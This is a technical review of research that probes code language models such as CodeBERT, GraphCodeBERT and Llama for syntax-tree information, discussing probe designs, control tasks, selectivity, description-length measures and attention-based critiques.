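In `a*b+c`, only `a` and `b` are related. `+` and `c` share a parent but don't count because they are adjacent. If a head gave high weights to four pairs of tokens, including `a` and `b`, 25 percent of those pairs would be related. Choosing at random from the ten possible pairs would give 10 percent on average.

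A head that always attends to the token two places back would find the pair `a` and `b` regardless of what the code contains. Wan and colleagues therefore also measure how much a head's weights at given positions vary from one snippet to the next. High variability suggests that the head's attention depends on content rather than position.

They conclude that attention in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT aligns strongly with the syntax tree. For example, a head in CodeBERT's fifth layer links `if`, `exit_code`, `not` and `None`, which belong to the same `if` statement. This is a weaker claim than *AST-Probe*'s. Whether tokens share a parent concerns only the lowest level of the tree, so a head could score well without distinguishing a loop inside a condition from the reverse. Attention weights also don't provide labels for the nodes.

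### Simpler questions about syntax

Most early probing studies tested for a single property instead of a whole tree. They covered more models, and their results show less benefit from training on code.

On the node-labelling task of Karmakar and Robbes, CodeBERTa scored highest, at 92.55 percent, and GraphCodeBERT lowest, at 85.50. The English model BERT did slightly better than CodeBERT. *AST-Probe* ranks the same models in the opposite order on Python, with GraphCodeBERT at the top and CodeBERTa below all the other trained models. Karmakar and Robbes used Java, but a complete reversal suggests that the two probes measure different things. GraphCodeBERT's training on relations between variables does not help when the token alone reveals the node type. Karmakar and Robbes offer a similar explanation for its low score.

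Troshin and Chirkova designed tasks that depend more on context. In one of them, the probe predicts the path from the root of the AST to a token, written as a list of child numbers. In `a*b+c`, the path to `b` is [1, 3], because `b` is the third child of the first child of the root. In `a+b*c`, it is [3, 1]. They kept the 15 most common paths and compared the probe with a baseline that gives each token its most frequent path. In a second task, the probe predicts the depth of a function's AST, and the baseline predicts it from the number of tokens. The other six tasks concern variables, data flow, correctness and readability.

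The probes beat these baselines on all eight tasks, and BERT trailed the code models on six. The exceptions were readability and a task called Algorithm, where the code models did no better than BERT and barely better than a baseline that counts which tokens occur. For Algorithm, Troshin and Chirkova collected 934 Python solutions to one competition problem, 550 of them correct, and trained a probe to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They conclude that the models may fail to recognise when two programs are semantically equivalent. The evidence for this is thin because there were few examples, the probe received only the average of all the hidden states in a program, and a correct solution often differs from a wrong one by a single comparison. A multi-layer probe gave similar results, so the limits of a linear classifier probably don't fully explain the poor performance.

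Karmakar and Robbes (2023) extended their earlier work to 15 tasks and eight code models in *INSPECT*, again with BERT for comparison. Each task has 10,000 Java methods, divided equally among the labels so that favouring one label doesn't raise a probe's accuracy. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the tasks.

| Task | Guessing | BERT | Best code model | Code models above BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
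| Category of a keyword, operator or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 8 of 8 |
| Whether two neighbouring tokens have been swapped | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 7 of 8 |
| Deepest level of indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 2 of 8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 2 of 8 |
| Number of different operators | 10 | 20.4 | 24.0 | 4 of 8 |

Training on code helps most with classifying single tokens by category. The probe might train on `int` and `double` and then have to classify `float`, so memorising individual tokens is not enough. Another task swaps tokens to create syntax errors such as `int = foo 4;`. Only CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT detect these errors at all well, and the other six code models score below 55 percent.

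Among Karmakar and Robbes's probing tasks, predicting indentation comes closest to recovering the syntax tree. They strip tabs and line breaks before the models see the code, so the probe has to infer the depth of indentation from how the blocks are nested. BERT ranks third on this task, behind CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. It also ranks third on cyclomatic complexity and sixth of the nine models over all 15 tasks, ahead of CodeBERTa and two models trained specifically on Java. Karmakar and Robbes attribute BERT's rankings to the weakness of the code models, since BERT's own scores on these tasks are low.

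*AST-Probe* rebuilds three quarters of a tree from CodeBERT, while *INSPECT* cannot determine how many paths run through a method, perhaps because their probes have different inputs and tasks. *AST-Probe* uses a hidden state for every token and makes a small prediction at each gap between tokens. For most of its tasks, *INSPECT* uses a single vector for the entire method, from which a linear probe has to extract an exact count. Karmakar and Robbes found that the probes were much better at recognising a count of zero than at telling other counts apart. Low scores on such tasks may therefore reflect the difficulty of counting more than a lack of syntactic information.

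Most of the code models beat BERT on six of Troshin and Chirkova's eight tasks but on only seven of *INSPECT*'s 15. To explain the gap, Karmakar and Robbes point to differences in the tasks and the data. They could select balanced sets from eight million methods, whereas Troshin and Chirkova derived most of their tasks from 10,000, and in one of those tasks a probe could reach 90 percent by always giving the same answer. In both studies, the models with the best results tend to have training objectives suited to code. GraphCodeBERT, for example, does best at predicting data flow, which was part of its training.

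### Small networks that receive the tree as input

*DeepCodeProbe* extends the approach to four much smaller networks, each built for one task. AST-NN and FuncGNN detect clones, which are pieces of code that are near-copies of each other or do the same thing. SummarizationTF and CodeSumDRL write short descriptions of code. The models above have to work out a program's structure from its text, but these four receive it as input, either as an AST or, for FuncGNN, as a control-flow graph, which records which statements can follow which. The probe therefore tests how much of that structure the network retains.

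The study keeps the names d, c and u but changes their meaning. Its d is a node's position when the nodes are numbered level by level, c lists the node's children or connections, and u is a numerical code for its label. The accuracies in percent were:

| Network | d | c | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN (C) | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| AST-NN (Java) | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| SummarizationTF | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
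| CodeSumDRL | 41.6 | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| FuncGNN | 43.4 | 98.5 | 39.3 |

*DeepCodeProbe* concludes that none of the networks represents the full syntax, and contrasts this with the higher scores for large language models. The two sets of scores are not comparable, because the labels, inputs and scoring method all differ from *AST-Probe*'s. The results do suggest that a network keeps the structure its task requires. FuncGNN, for example, learns to predict how many edits would turn one control-flow graph into another. It needs the graphs' connections to do this, and the probe recovers them almost perfectly.

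In a second, easier experiment, the probe only had to predict whether a node has any children. Accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 percent for AST-NN and to 74 percent for SummarizationTF. *DeepCodeProbe* takes this as evidence that the networks learn an abstraction of the syntax, but the figures are hard to judge without the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. CodeSumDRL scored 43 percent on the same task, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing if each node is scored separately.

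### Early layers or middle layers?

Across the encoder studies, probes generally recover the tree best from the middle layers. In *AST-Probe*, CodeBERT's best layer is the fifth of twelve in all three languages, GraphCodeBERT's is the fourth or fifth, and CodeT5's is between the sixth and eighth. Troshin and Chirkova usually got their best results on syntax from layers 4 to 10, and *INSPECT* cites Wan and colleagues for the same pattern.

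A study of newer models seems to contradict this. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) probed two decoders from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These have 8 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 84 to 223 million for the models in *INSPECT*. At each layer, they used a linear probe to predict the type of AST node that a token belongs to. Accuracy is highest in the earliest layers, falls to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then recovers.

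Yin and colleagues found that the layers where the probe does worst, 8 to 15 in Llama and 31 to 43 in Qwen, are also layers where functions that do the same thing have highly similar average hidden states. They compared functions written in different programming languages, and functions before and after replacing the variable names with random strings. They call these layers "concept layers", where the model represents what the code does mostly regardless of how it is written, and they suggest that the probe's accuracy recovers in later layers because the model has to produce valid syntax again.

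The conflict with the encoder studies may come from a difference in tasks rather than models. A node's type can often be predicted from the token alone, and the earliest layers preserve the token's identity best. A tree depends on relations between tokens, which the model has to compute first. In *AST-Probe*, the initial token vectors gave an F1 of only 0.36 on Python, so they are close to the worst layer for recovering whole trees.

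*INSPECT* provides the best test of this explanation because it runs both sorts of task on the same models. Classifying keywords and operators works best at the very first layer, while tasks on code structure, such as cyclomatic complexity and indentation, peak in the early-middle or middle layers. Troshin and Chirkova's path task also assigns a label to a single token, but the token alone does not determine the label, and the middle layers do best. The best layer therefore seems to depend on how much the answer relies on context, not on whether the label belongs to one token or to many.

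This makes a real conflict unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Yin and colleagues describe no baseline that predicts the node type from the token alone. Such a baseline would show how much of the accuracy in the early layers comes from token recognition. They could also restrict the probe to ambiguous tokens, such as an opening parenthesis that may start a tuple, a call or a bracketed expression. If accuracy on those tokens rose towards the middle layers, the disagreement would disappear. If it fell there as well, decoders would differ from encoders in where they encode syntax, or in how easily a linear probe can recover it.

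Evidence on decoders is also limited in other ways. Karmakar and Robbes tried to include decoder-only models in *INSPECT* but dropped them for poor performance, possibly because such models train on a continuous stream of files and have no natural summary vector for a single function. Troshin and Chirkova found that the decoder half of encoder-decoder models did worse than the encoder half, or no better, on almost all tasks. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues tried to recover a whole tree from a decoder. Doing so would require changes to *AST-Probe*, which reads each inner node from a gap between tokens that the decoder reaches before it has processed the rest of the constituent. A fairer test would read each constituent from its last token, when the decoder has processed all of it.

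## How can one tell what the model represents from what the probe has learned?

*AST-Probe* trains about 100,000 weights on 20,000 parsed functions, so the probe itself could learn some of the grammar. The probe's score may therefore reflect both what the code model represents and what the probe learned from the parsed examples. Most methods for separating the two come from research on English.

### Labels that a probe can only memorise

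In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on labels that have nothing to do with language. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "cat" is assigned the adverb tag, every "cat" in the training and test data counts as an adverb, whatever the sentence around it. They draw the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones, so guessing the most common tag works about equally well on both tasks.

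Because each word keeps its tag, a probe can learn the control task by recognising the word and memorising the tag that goes with it. Grammatical information in the hidden state is no help. Hewitt and Liang then compare the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model trained on 5.5 billion words. The table gives accuracies in percent.

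| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, so it uses its extra capacity almost entirely to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduces accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not reliably help.

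Even the linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, memorises most of the random tags, and *AST-Probe* has more than twice as many weights. Trees also seem to be harder to probe selectively than tags. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word depends on, an MLP scored 92.3 percent on the real links and 93.0 percent on a control task that randomly gave each word type a fixed rule for attaching to itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence.

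Selectivity can change the ranking of layers. A linear probe reaches 97.2 percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 on its second and 96.3 on an untrained recurrent layer, so by accuracy the second layer looks hardly better than random weights. But the selectivities are 26.0, 31.4 and 20.6 respectively, which ranks the second layer first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe finds it harder to recognise the word from the second layer, so it has to rely more on what the layer has computed from context. A control task could test whether the same explanation applies to Yin and colleagues' finding that node types are easiest to predict from the earliest layers of a code model.

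### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction that control tasks are meant to draw. Their argument has four premises:

1. Probing is an attempt to estimate how much information the hidden states R hold about a property T. The standard measure is mutual information, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known.
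2. A probe can only underestimate this quantity. Its average loss in bits is never below H(T|R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate, and no probe is too powerful.
3. The hidden states contain no more information about T than the text S, because the model computes them from the text by a fixed procedure, and processing cannot add information. So I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).
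4. They contain no less either, provided that different inputs never produce the same hidden states. One could then recover the text from the hidden states in principle, so I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S).

It follows that I(T;R) = I(T;S) for any model that meets the condition in the fourth premise, trained or untrained. We would therefore learn only about the language from a perfect probe, and nothing about the model.

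How far an English sentence determines its own structure is still an open question, but a program's tokens fully determine its AST, because a parser computes the tree from them. The entropy of the tree given the tokens, H(T|S), is therefore 0, and the hidden states of a complete program contain all the information in the tree. If models were scored by how much of this information their hidden states contain, CodeBERT, the English model RoBERTa and a copy of CodeBERT with random layers would all score 100 percent.

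The third premise is a theorem. The fourth is plausible because there are infinitely many more possible vectors than texts, so even randomly drawn vectors would almost never coincide. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of real computers, but accounting for it is unlikely to restore the distinction. A hidden state of 768 numbers at 32 bits each can hold 24,576 bits, and encoding 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes fewer than 800.

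Researchers who restrict their probes want to know whether simple operations can extract the syntax tree from a model's vectors, since the model's own later layers have to work with the same vectors. A tree can be present but hard to extract, as *AST-Probe*'s baseline of random layers shows. Those layers should preserve the whole tree, yet the probe scored only about half as well on them as on the trained ones, so the entire difference must come from how easily the probe can extract the tree.

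Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, but object that nobody had defined it properly. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough. In their own experiments, they used the best probes they could find to compare how much BERT's hidden states and context-free word vectors reveal about a word's part of speech in eleven languages. In theory, the hidden states can never be less informative. But because the probes had to learn from limited data, the estimated advantage of the hidden states was zero or slightly negative in six languages.

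They also criticise control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. This criticism is fair for code too, since a parser recognises `while` as the start of a loop by looking it up in a fixed list of keywords. But when a probe succeeds by memorising, its success shows only that the hidden state identifies the token, and the model's input already does that.

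*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. This probe scored 74.48 percent on randomly assigned tags and had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite ranking. Success on random labels depends partly on how clearly the model's vectors identify each word, but using a control task to judge a probe assumes that it depends on the probe alone.

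A high selectivity does not show that a layer has learned anything from context. Hewitt and Liang report a selectivity of 20.6 for an untrained layer, which comes from the trained word vectors beneath it. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, takes a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is a stronger reading than Hewitt and Liang's results support.

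### Measuring effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) defines ease of extraction by how few bits one person needs to send a data set's labels to another when both already have the hidden states. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. With a probe, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to it. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits for 0.9.

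The receiver does not have the trained probe, so its cost has to count as well. In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}})

where x stands for the hidden states and y for the labels, t_i is the number of labels sent after block i, and p_i is the probe trained on those labels.

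In an invented example, a probe labels 800 gaps between tokens, and there are 16 possible labels, so an unpredicted label takes 4 bits to encode. The table compares real labels with arbitrary ones that the probe has to memorise.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Cost of real labels | Cost of arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 100 × 4 = 400 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
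| Next 200 | 200 | 200 × 0.5 = 100 | 200 × 2 = 400 |
| Last 400 | 400 | 400 × 0.25 = 100 | 400 × 0.25 = 100 |
| Total | | 700 bits | 1,200 bits |

By the last block of data, the probe predicts both kinds of label equally well, so its final accuracy might not distinguish them. The code length does distinguish them, because the probe learned the real labels from fewer examples.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, an MLP scored 93.7 percent on real tags and 96.3 percent on random ones. Accuracy would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better, but the online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe sizes and designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

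Code length also separates trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy does. Of the tasks tested, labelling the phrases of a sentence is the closest to labelling the inner nodes of an AST. Accuracy on this task was 75.9 percent with bare word vectors, 77.6 percent with random layers and 86.4 percent with ELMo's trained first layer. The online code lengths were 1,149, 1,081 and 570 kilobits. Compared with the bare word vectors, the code was 6 percent shorter with random layers, which mix context without training, and about half as long with the trained layer.

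Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Sender and receiver agree on a distribution α over possible weights before training. Training produces a narrower distribution β, and the first term is the number of bits needed to describe β given α. Weights that don't need precise values take few bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels, averaged over weights θ drawn from β. Minimising the sum also prunes units the probe does not need. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

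Description length goes a long way towards answering Pimentel and colleagues, because two sets of hidden states can contain the same information and still need descriptions of the labels that differ in length. The interpretation is especially clear for programs. An ideal receiver who could recover the program from its hidden states and parse it would need no message, so all the bits a probe needs measure how hard the syntax is to extract, rather than missing information. That difficulty still depends on the type of probe and how it is trained. The online code would be simple to apply to the node labels in *AST-Probe*, since the probe already assigns probabilities to them. The ranking of the gaps would need a different loss, because a ranking loss does not yield probabilities.

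### What each comparison rules out

Researchers usually judge a probe by comparing it with a weaker or deliberately spoiled version of the experiment. The common comparisons answer different questions:

| Comparison | A large gap rules out that … | It leaves open whether … |
|---|---|---|
| Bare embeddings | token identity and position explain the score | the probe learned rules about context |
| Untrained layers | any mixing of neighbouring tokens would do | the model had to be trained on code |
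| Shuffled labels | label frequencies or leaked answers explain the score | the probe memorised labels for tokens |
| Control task | the probe memorised labels for tokens | it memorised longer patterns |
| Trivial trees | typical tree shapes explain the score | the probe relied on telltale tokens |

With a smaller probe, by contrast, a small gap is reassuring, because a score that barely drops after a large cut in the probe's size or training data did not depend on great capacity. Hernández López and colleagues tried 8 to 512 dimensions in their *AST-Probe* experiments to find the size with the highest F1, not to test this, and they did not check how much each size could memorise.

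Shuffled labels are easy to confuse with a control task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences for several tasks, including one with nested brackets. On that task, probes trained on shuffled labels had accuracies between 0.2415 and 0.2432, against 0.2423 for a baseline that uses only position, while probes trained on the real labels reached 1.000. Shuffling is a good check for mistakes in the experiment but a poor test of memorising, because what a probe memorises from shuffled sequences doesn't help it on new ones, so even a huge probe would score at the baseline. In their control task, Hewitt and Liang fixed the label of each word so that memorising would help on new sequences.

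A control task can also target a shortcut other than the word itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes did better than the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position is a possible shortcut for code probes too, because ASTs tend to branch to the right.

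Among the code probes described so far, baselines are much more common than control tasks. *AST-Probe* used two baselines and no control task. Wan and colleagues, Karmakar and Robbes, and Troshin and Chirkova also used baselines, such as random trees or guessing. Jin and Rinard, who probed for program behaviour, used an alternative semantics that reassigns the meanings of a language's operations. This serves a purpose similar to a control task's.

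### A tree that is right for the wrong reason

The simplest trivial tree splits off the first token, then the next, and so on to the end. For any five tokens, the predicted syntactic distances are (4, 3, 2, 1), the same as the true distances for `a+b*c`. With the right labels, these distances are enough to rebuild the expression's AST perfectly, with `b*c` as a product inside a sum.

For `a*b+c` the true distances are (2, 1, 3, 1). With the correct label for each gap, the right-branching guess puts a `product` node over all five tokens and a `sum` node over `b+c`, which is the structure of `a*(b+c)`. Neither constituent is correct, so F1 is 0.

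Unlabelled scoring would be more lenient. Half of the spans match if one compares the two binary trees before removing the empty nodes, since both trees contain the whole expression and `+c`. A probe that had learned only that ASTs lean right would therefore score perfectly on one expression and partially on the other. Testing on pairs like these, with equal numbers of each kind of expression, would reveal this.

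Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, use a stronger baseline of this sort. For each sentence length, they count how often each pair of positions is linked in the training data, then predict the tree made of the most common links for every sentence of that length, regardless of its words. An equivalent baseline for code could average the heights at each gap over all functions with the same number of tokens, though long functions would rarely match exactly in length.

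### A control task for syntax trees

Hewitt and Liang's method does not carry over directly, because an AST assigns numbers and labels to the gaps between tokens. A natural substitute is to fix a random number for each pair of neighbouring token types. The following construction is an illustration, not a published experiment. It treats all names as one type and draws these numbers once:

| Neighbouring types | Random number |
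|---|---|
| name, `*` | 3 |
| `*`, name | 5 |
| name, `+` | 2 |
| `+`, name | 4 |

The expression `a*b+c` then gets the distances (3, 5, 2, 4). Splitting at the largest distance separates `a*` from `b+c`, and the next split separates `b+` from `c`. For `a+b*c` the distances are (2, 4, 3, 5), which first separate `c` from the rest and then `a+` from `b*`. If a snippet contains the same pair twice, the procedure splits at the leftmost one. Each pair also gets a random node label. The empty label ∅ is as frequent as in real trees, so that the control trees have about as many constituents. Single tokens get random labels in the same way.

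The control trees are unrelated to the grammar of any language, but a probe can learn them by memorising the table. Training *AST-Probe* on them with the same hidden states, dimensions and number of functions would give a selectivity in F1. If the probe scored 0.75 on real trees and 0.70 on control trees, it could be succeeding mostly by memorising pairs. A control score of 0.30 would make that explanation much less likely.

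The outcome is hard to guess from the number of weights alone. The probe predicts the number for a gap from the squared distance between two projected vectors, which does not depend on their order. If every token type had one fixed vector, the probe would have to give `x (` and `( x` the same number, but the random table can give them different ones. The probe may therefore be worse at memorising than an ordinary linear classifier of similar size. One wrong number near the top of a tree can also make many constituents wrong, so it would be sensible to report both F1 and how many gaps the probe ranks correctly.

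In *AST-Probe*'s bare-embedding baseline, the probe has access to the two tokens and their positions, but it scored less than half of what it did with CodeBERT's trained layers. Memorised pairs therefore cannot explain most of the result. Longer patterns might explain it, such as a condition followed by a colon and the first token of a new statement. Assigning the random numbers to groups of four tokens would test this, but many groups in the test functions would never have occurred in training, so even a probe that had memorised every training group would score well below 1.

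### Nonsense words and nearby words

A probe meant to detect syntax can also rely on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary English sentences, then tested them on a separate set of sentences, both unchanged and with many nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by invented words. The invented words had matching grammatical endings, so the syntax trees stayed the same. A probe that relied only on syntax should have scored the same on both versions.

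All scores fell. A probe trained to recover the links of the tree lost an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, though BERT still beat the word-vector baseline by 20.4 points. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, scored here by the correlation between true and predicted distances, did worse relative to its baselines. BERT's lead over the baseline that predicts the most common tree for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2, at 0.580, fell below the baseline that links each word to the next, at 0.584.

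Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models fail to represent syntax, because the probes were trained on real words and may have learned to use their meaning. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but the researchers didn't have enough invented words to do so.

Distance between words is another cue. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes favour nearby words, and that it made little difference whether a word was unexpected in its context. They suggest that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. This seems to conflict with the nonsense-word results, but an unexpected word, such as "ideas" after "green", still has a familiar vector that marks it as a noun, which an invented word lacks.

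In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) examined each grammatical relation separately in five language models. Average accuracy drops steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. Accuracy is also lower for relations whose heads (the words that others depend on) are more diverse. It is highest for fixed combinations, such as the auxiliary in a passive verb, and low for clauses that modify another clause, although these are about as frequent. Distance and the diversity of heads together predict most of the variation between relations.

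Some relations in code always join the same elements, while others vary widely. In Python, an `elif` always belongs to an `if`, but an argument can belong to a call of any function. The finding suggests scoring these two kinds of relation separately, since an average could hide that a probe succeeds mainly on fixed combinations. Researchers can also vary the distance between related tokens without changing the rest of the structure, for example by replacing the condition in `while x:` with `while x < f(a, b, c):` and checking whether the probe still attaches the loop's body correctly. A drop in accuracy could come from either the probe or the model, because the model may itself represent distant relations less clearly.

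*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) takes a different approach, testing for distinctions that are absent from the probe's training labels. It compares questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In the trees used for training, the subject and verb of the inner clause are one link apart in all three, so the labels cannot have produced a difference in predicted distance. Yet in all 13 models and at most layers, the predicted distance was shorter in the "think" question than in the "see" question, and longer in the "expect" question. The differences were modest, at about 5 to 20 percent of the predicted distance, and they depend on a chosen set of sentence types.

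Code allows the same kind of test. In `x = 1`, the gap between `x` and `=` has the same height whether the statement stands alone or inside three loops, because height is measured upwards from the tokens. If the predicted height changed steadily with the number of loops, the hidden states would carry information about nesting that the probe had not learned from the labels for that gap. The test would need a probe trained on the heights themselves, since *AST-Probe* learns only their order within a snippet.

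### Renaming identifiers

The nonsense-word test is easier to run on code than on English, because programmers may choose almost any name. These two loops have the same AST apart from the text of the names:

```
for item in basket:            for blick in frope:
    total += item.price            dax += blick.wug
```

In the left-hand version, a model can use the familiar pairing of `item` and `price`, or the fact that `total` is often the target of `+=`. The right-hand version leaves only keywords, punctuation, layout and the repetition of `blick`. The parser treats every name alike, so there is no need to match parts of speech, and a program can generate as many invented names as the experiment requires. One could therefore run both the test that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell carried out and the one for which they lacked the words:

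| Probe trained on | Tested on | A drop would suggest that … |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | Invented names | the probe, the model or both depend on familiar names |
| Invented names | Invented names | the model's hidden states themselves depend on familiar names |

If the score fell in the first case and recovered in the second, the probe had learned a shortcut that the model's representation of syntax did not require. Troshin and Chirkova found that renaming identifiers had little effect on most of their tasks, which is encouraging, but those tasks concerned single properties, not whole trees.

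Invented names usually split into more tokens than common words do, and averaging more tokens changes the vector that the probe receives. A fair comparison would use replacement names that split into the same number of tokens as the original names. It would also rename each variable consistently, as above, because giving a variable a different name on each line would leave the syntax tree intact but change what the program does.

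## Why do some studies conclude that code models miss much of the syntax?

Some researchers examine attention weights directly or group hidden states without training a probe, and they reach much more pessimistic conclusions than the probing studies. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) concludes that code models fail to encode the relations between keywords or punctuation and identifiers (the names of variables and functions). Some of its objections to earlier work are right. But its own figures show that the models do encode these relations, though imperfectly, and its tests would miss some of the ways a model could represent a tree.

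### Which attention weights count?

Anand and colleagues turn each attention head into a graph, with an edge between two tokens if the attention weight between them exceeds a threshold. They compare this graph with a syntax graph, whose edges join tokens that share a parent in the AST, and compute precision and recall over edges instead of constituents.

Wan and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and reported only precision. Anand and colleagues object that this threshold discards more than 99.5 percent of all attention weights, and that the remaining ones cover only a small part of the syntax graph. A head can also reach high precision by following a trivial pattern. In the tuple `(a,b,c)`, all seven tokens share a parent, so the syntax graph has 21 edges. A head that always attends to the next token finds six of them, which gives 100 percent precision but only 29 percent recall. According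 to Anand and colleagues, the heads with the best precision often do little more than attend to the next token.

They are right that precision alone is not enough, but this shortcut would not have worked in Wan and colleagues' study, which did not count neighbouring tokens as related. The figure of 99.5 percent is also weaker evidence against the models than it seems. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a function of 200 tokens, that is at most 1.5 percent of the weights, whatever the model has learned.

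Anand and colleagues use a threshold of 0.05 instead, because most heads reach their highest F1 there. Even this threshold keeps less than 2 percent of the weights in the five models for which they give the distribution. At this threshold, they find that attention covers 30 to 40 percent of syntactic relations and about 50 percent of data-flow relations between variables. However, these figures describe only the head with the highest F1 in each layer. CodeBERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and different heads may cover different relations, so the model as a whole could cover far more than 40 percent of syntactic relations.

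The claim about identifiers is based on another measure, the number of edges one must add or delete to turn the attention head's graph into the syntax graph. The number per token is 1.5 to 2 times as high for the full syntax graph as for a version with only the edges between keywords, operators and punctuation. Anand and colleagues infer that attention does not contain the additional relations.

This doesn't follow. Suppose that the full graph has E additional edges and the head already contains a fraction r of them. Each edge it contains saves a deletion, and each edge it lacks requires an addition, so the cost changes by

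E(1 − r) − E r = E(1 − 2r)

The cost rises whenever r is below one half. At r = 0.4, the top of the range for syntactic relations in general, 100 additional edges would still raise the cost by 20. The cost would therefore rise even if the head covered relations with identifiers as well as it covered the others. Some of the additional edges also connect two identifiers, such as `a` and `b` in `a*b`, so the increase doesn't isolate the relations that the claim is about.

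### Attention against counting tokens

Another way to judge attention is to compare it with rules that ignore the code's structure. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this with CodeSyntax, a dataset of 1.3 million syntactic relations from 18,701 Python functions and another 860,000 relations from Java code. One type of relation goes from the name of a called function to its arguments, and another goes from the condition of a `while` loop to its body. An attention head gets a relation right if its largest weight from the first element goes to the first token of the second.

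Each type of relation gets the score of its best attention head, and the overall score is the average over all types. The simplest baseline always picks the token a fixed number of places ahead, using whichever number works best for each type. A second baseline picks the next occurrence of a fixed keyword. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. CuBERT is a code model with the same architecture as BERT.

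| | Python | Java | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | 43.6 | 52.7 | 47.1 |
| Better of offset and keyword | 49.4 | 60.4 | – |
| CuBERT | 39.2 | 39.7 | – |
| CodeBERT | 33.1 | 36.3 | 59.3 |
| RoBERTa (English text) | 34.5 | 34.7 | 62.7 |

All three models do worse than the fixed offset on code, but the two models tested on English easily beat it there. Training on code makes little difference, as in the probing studies. CodeBERT does slightly worse than RoBERTa in Python and slightly better in Java.

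The averages hide large differences between relations. For linking `if` to its `else` in Python, CuBERT scores 92.7 and the best fixed offset scores 5.7. The offset does better at linking a function's name to its arguments, scoring 93.2 against CuBERT's 59.3, because in a call like `f(x)` the first argument comes two tokens after the name. A special attention head is hardly necessary for finding something that is nearly always in the same place.

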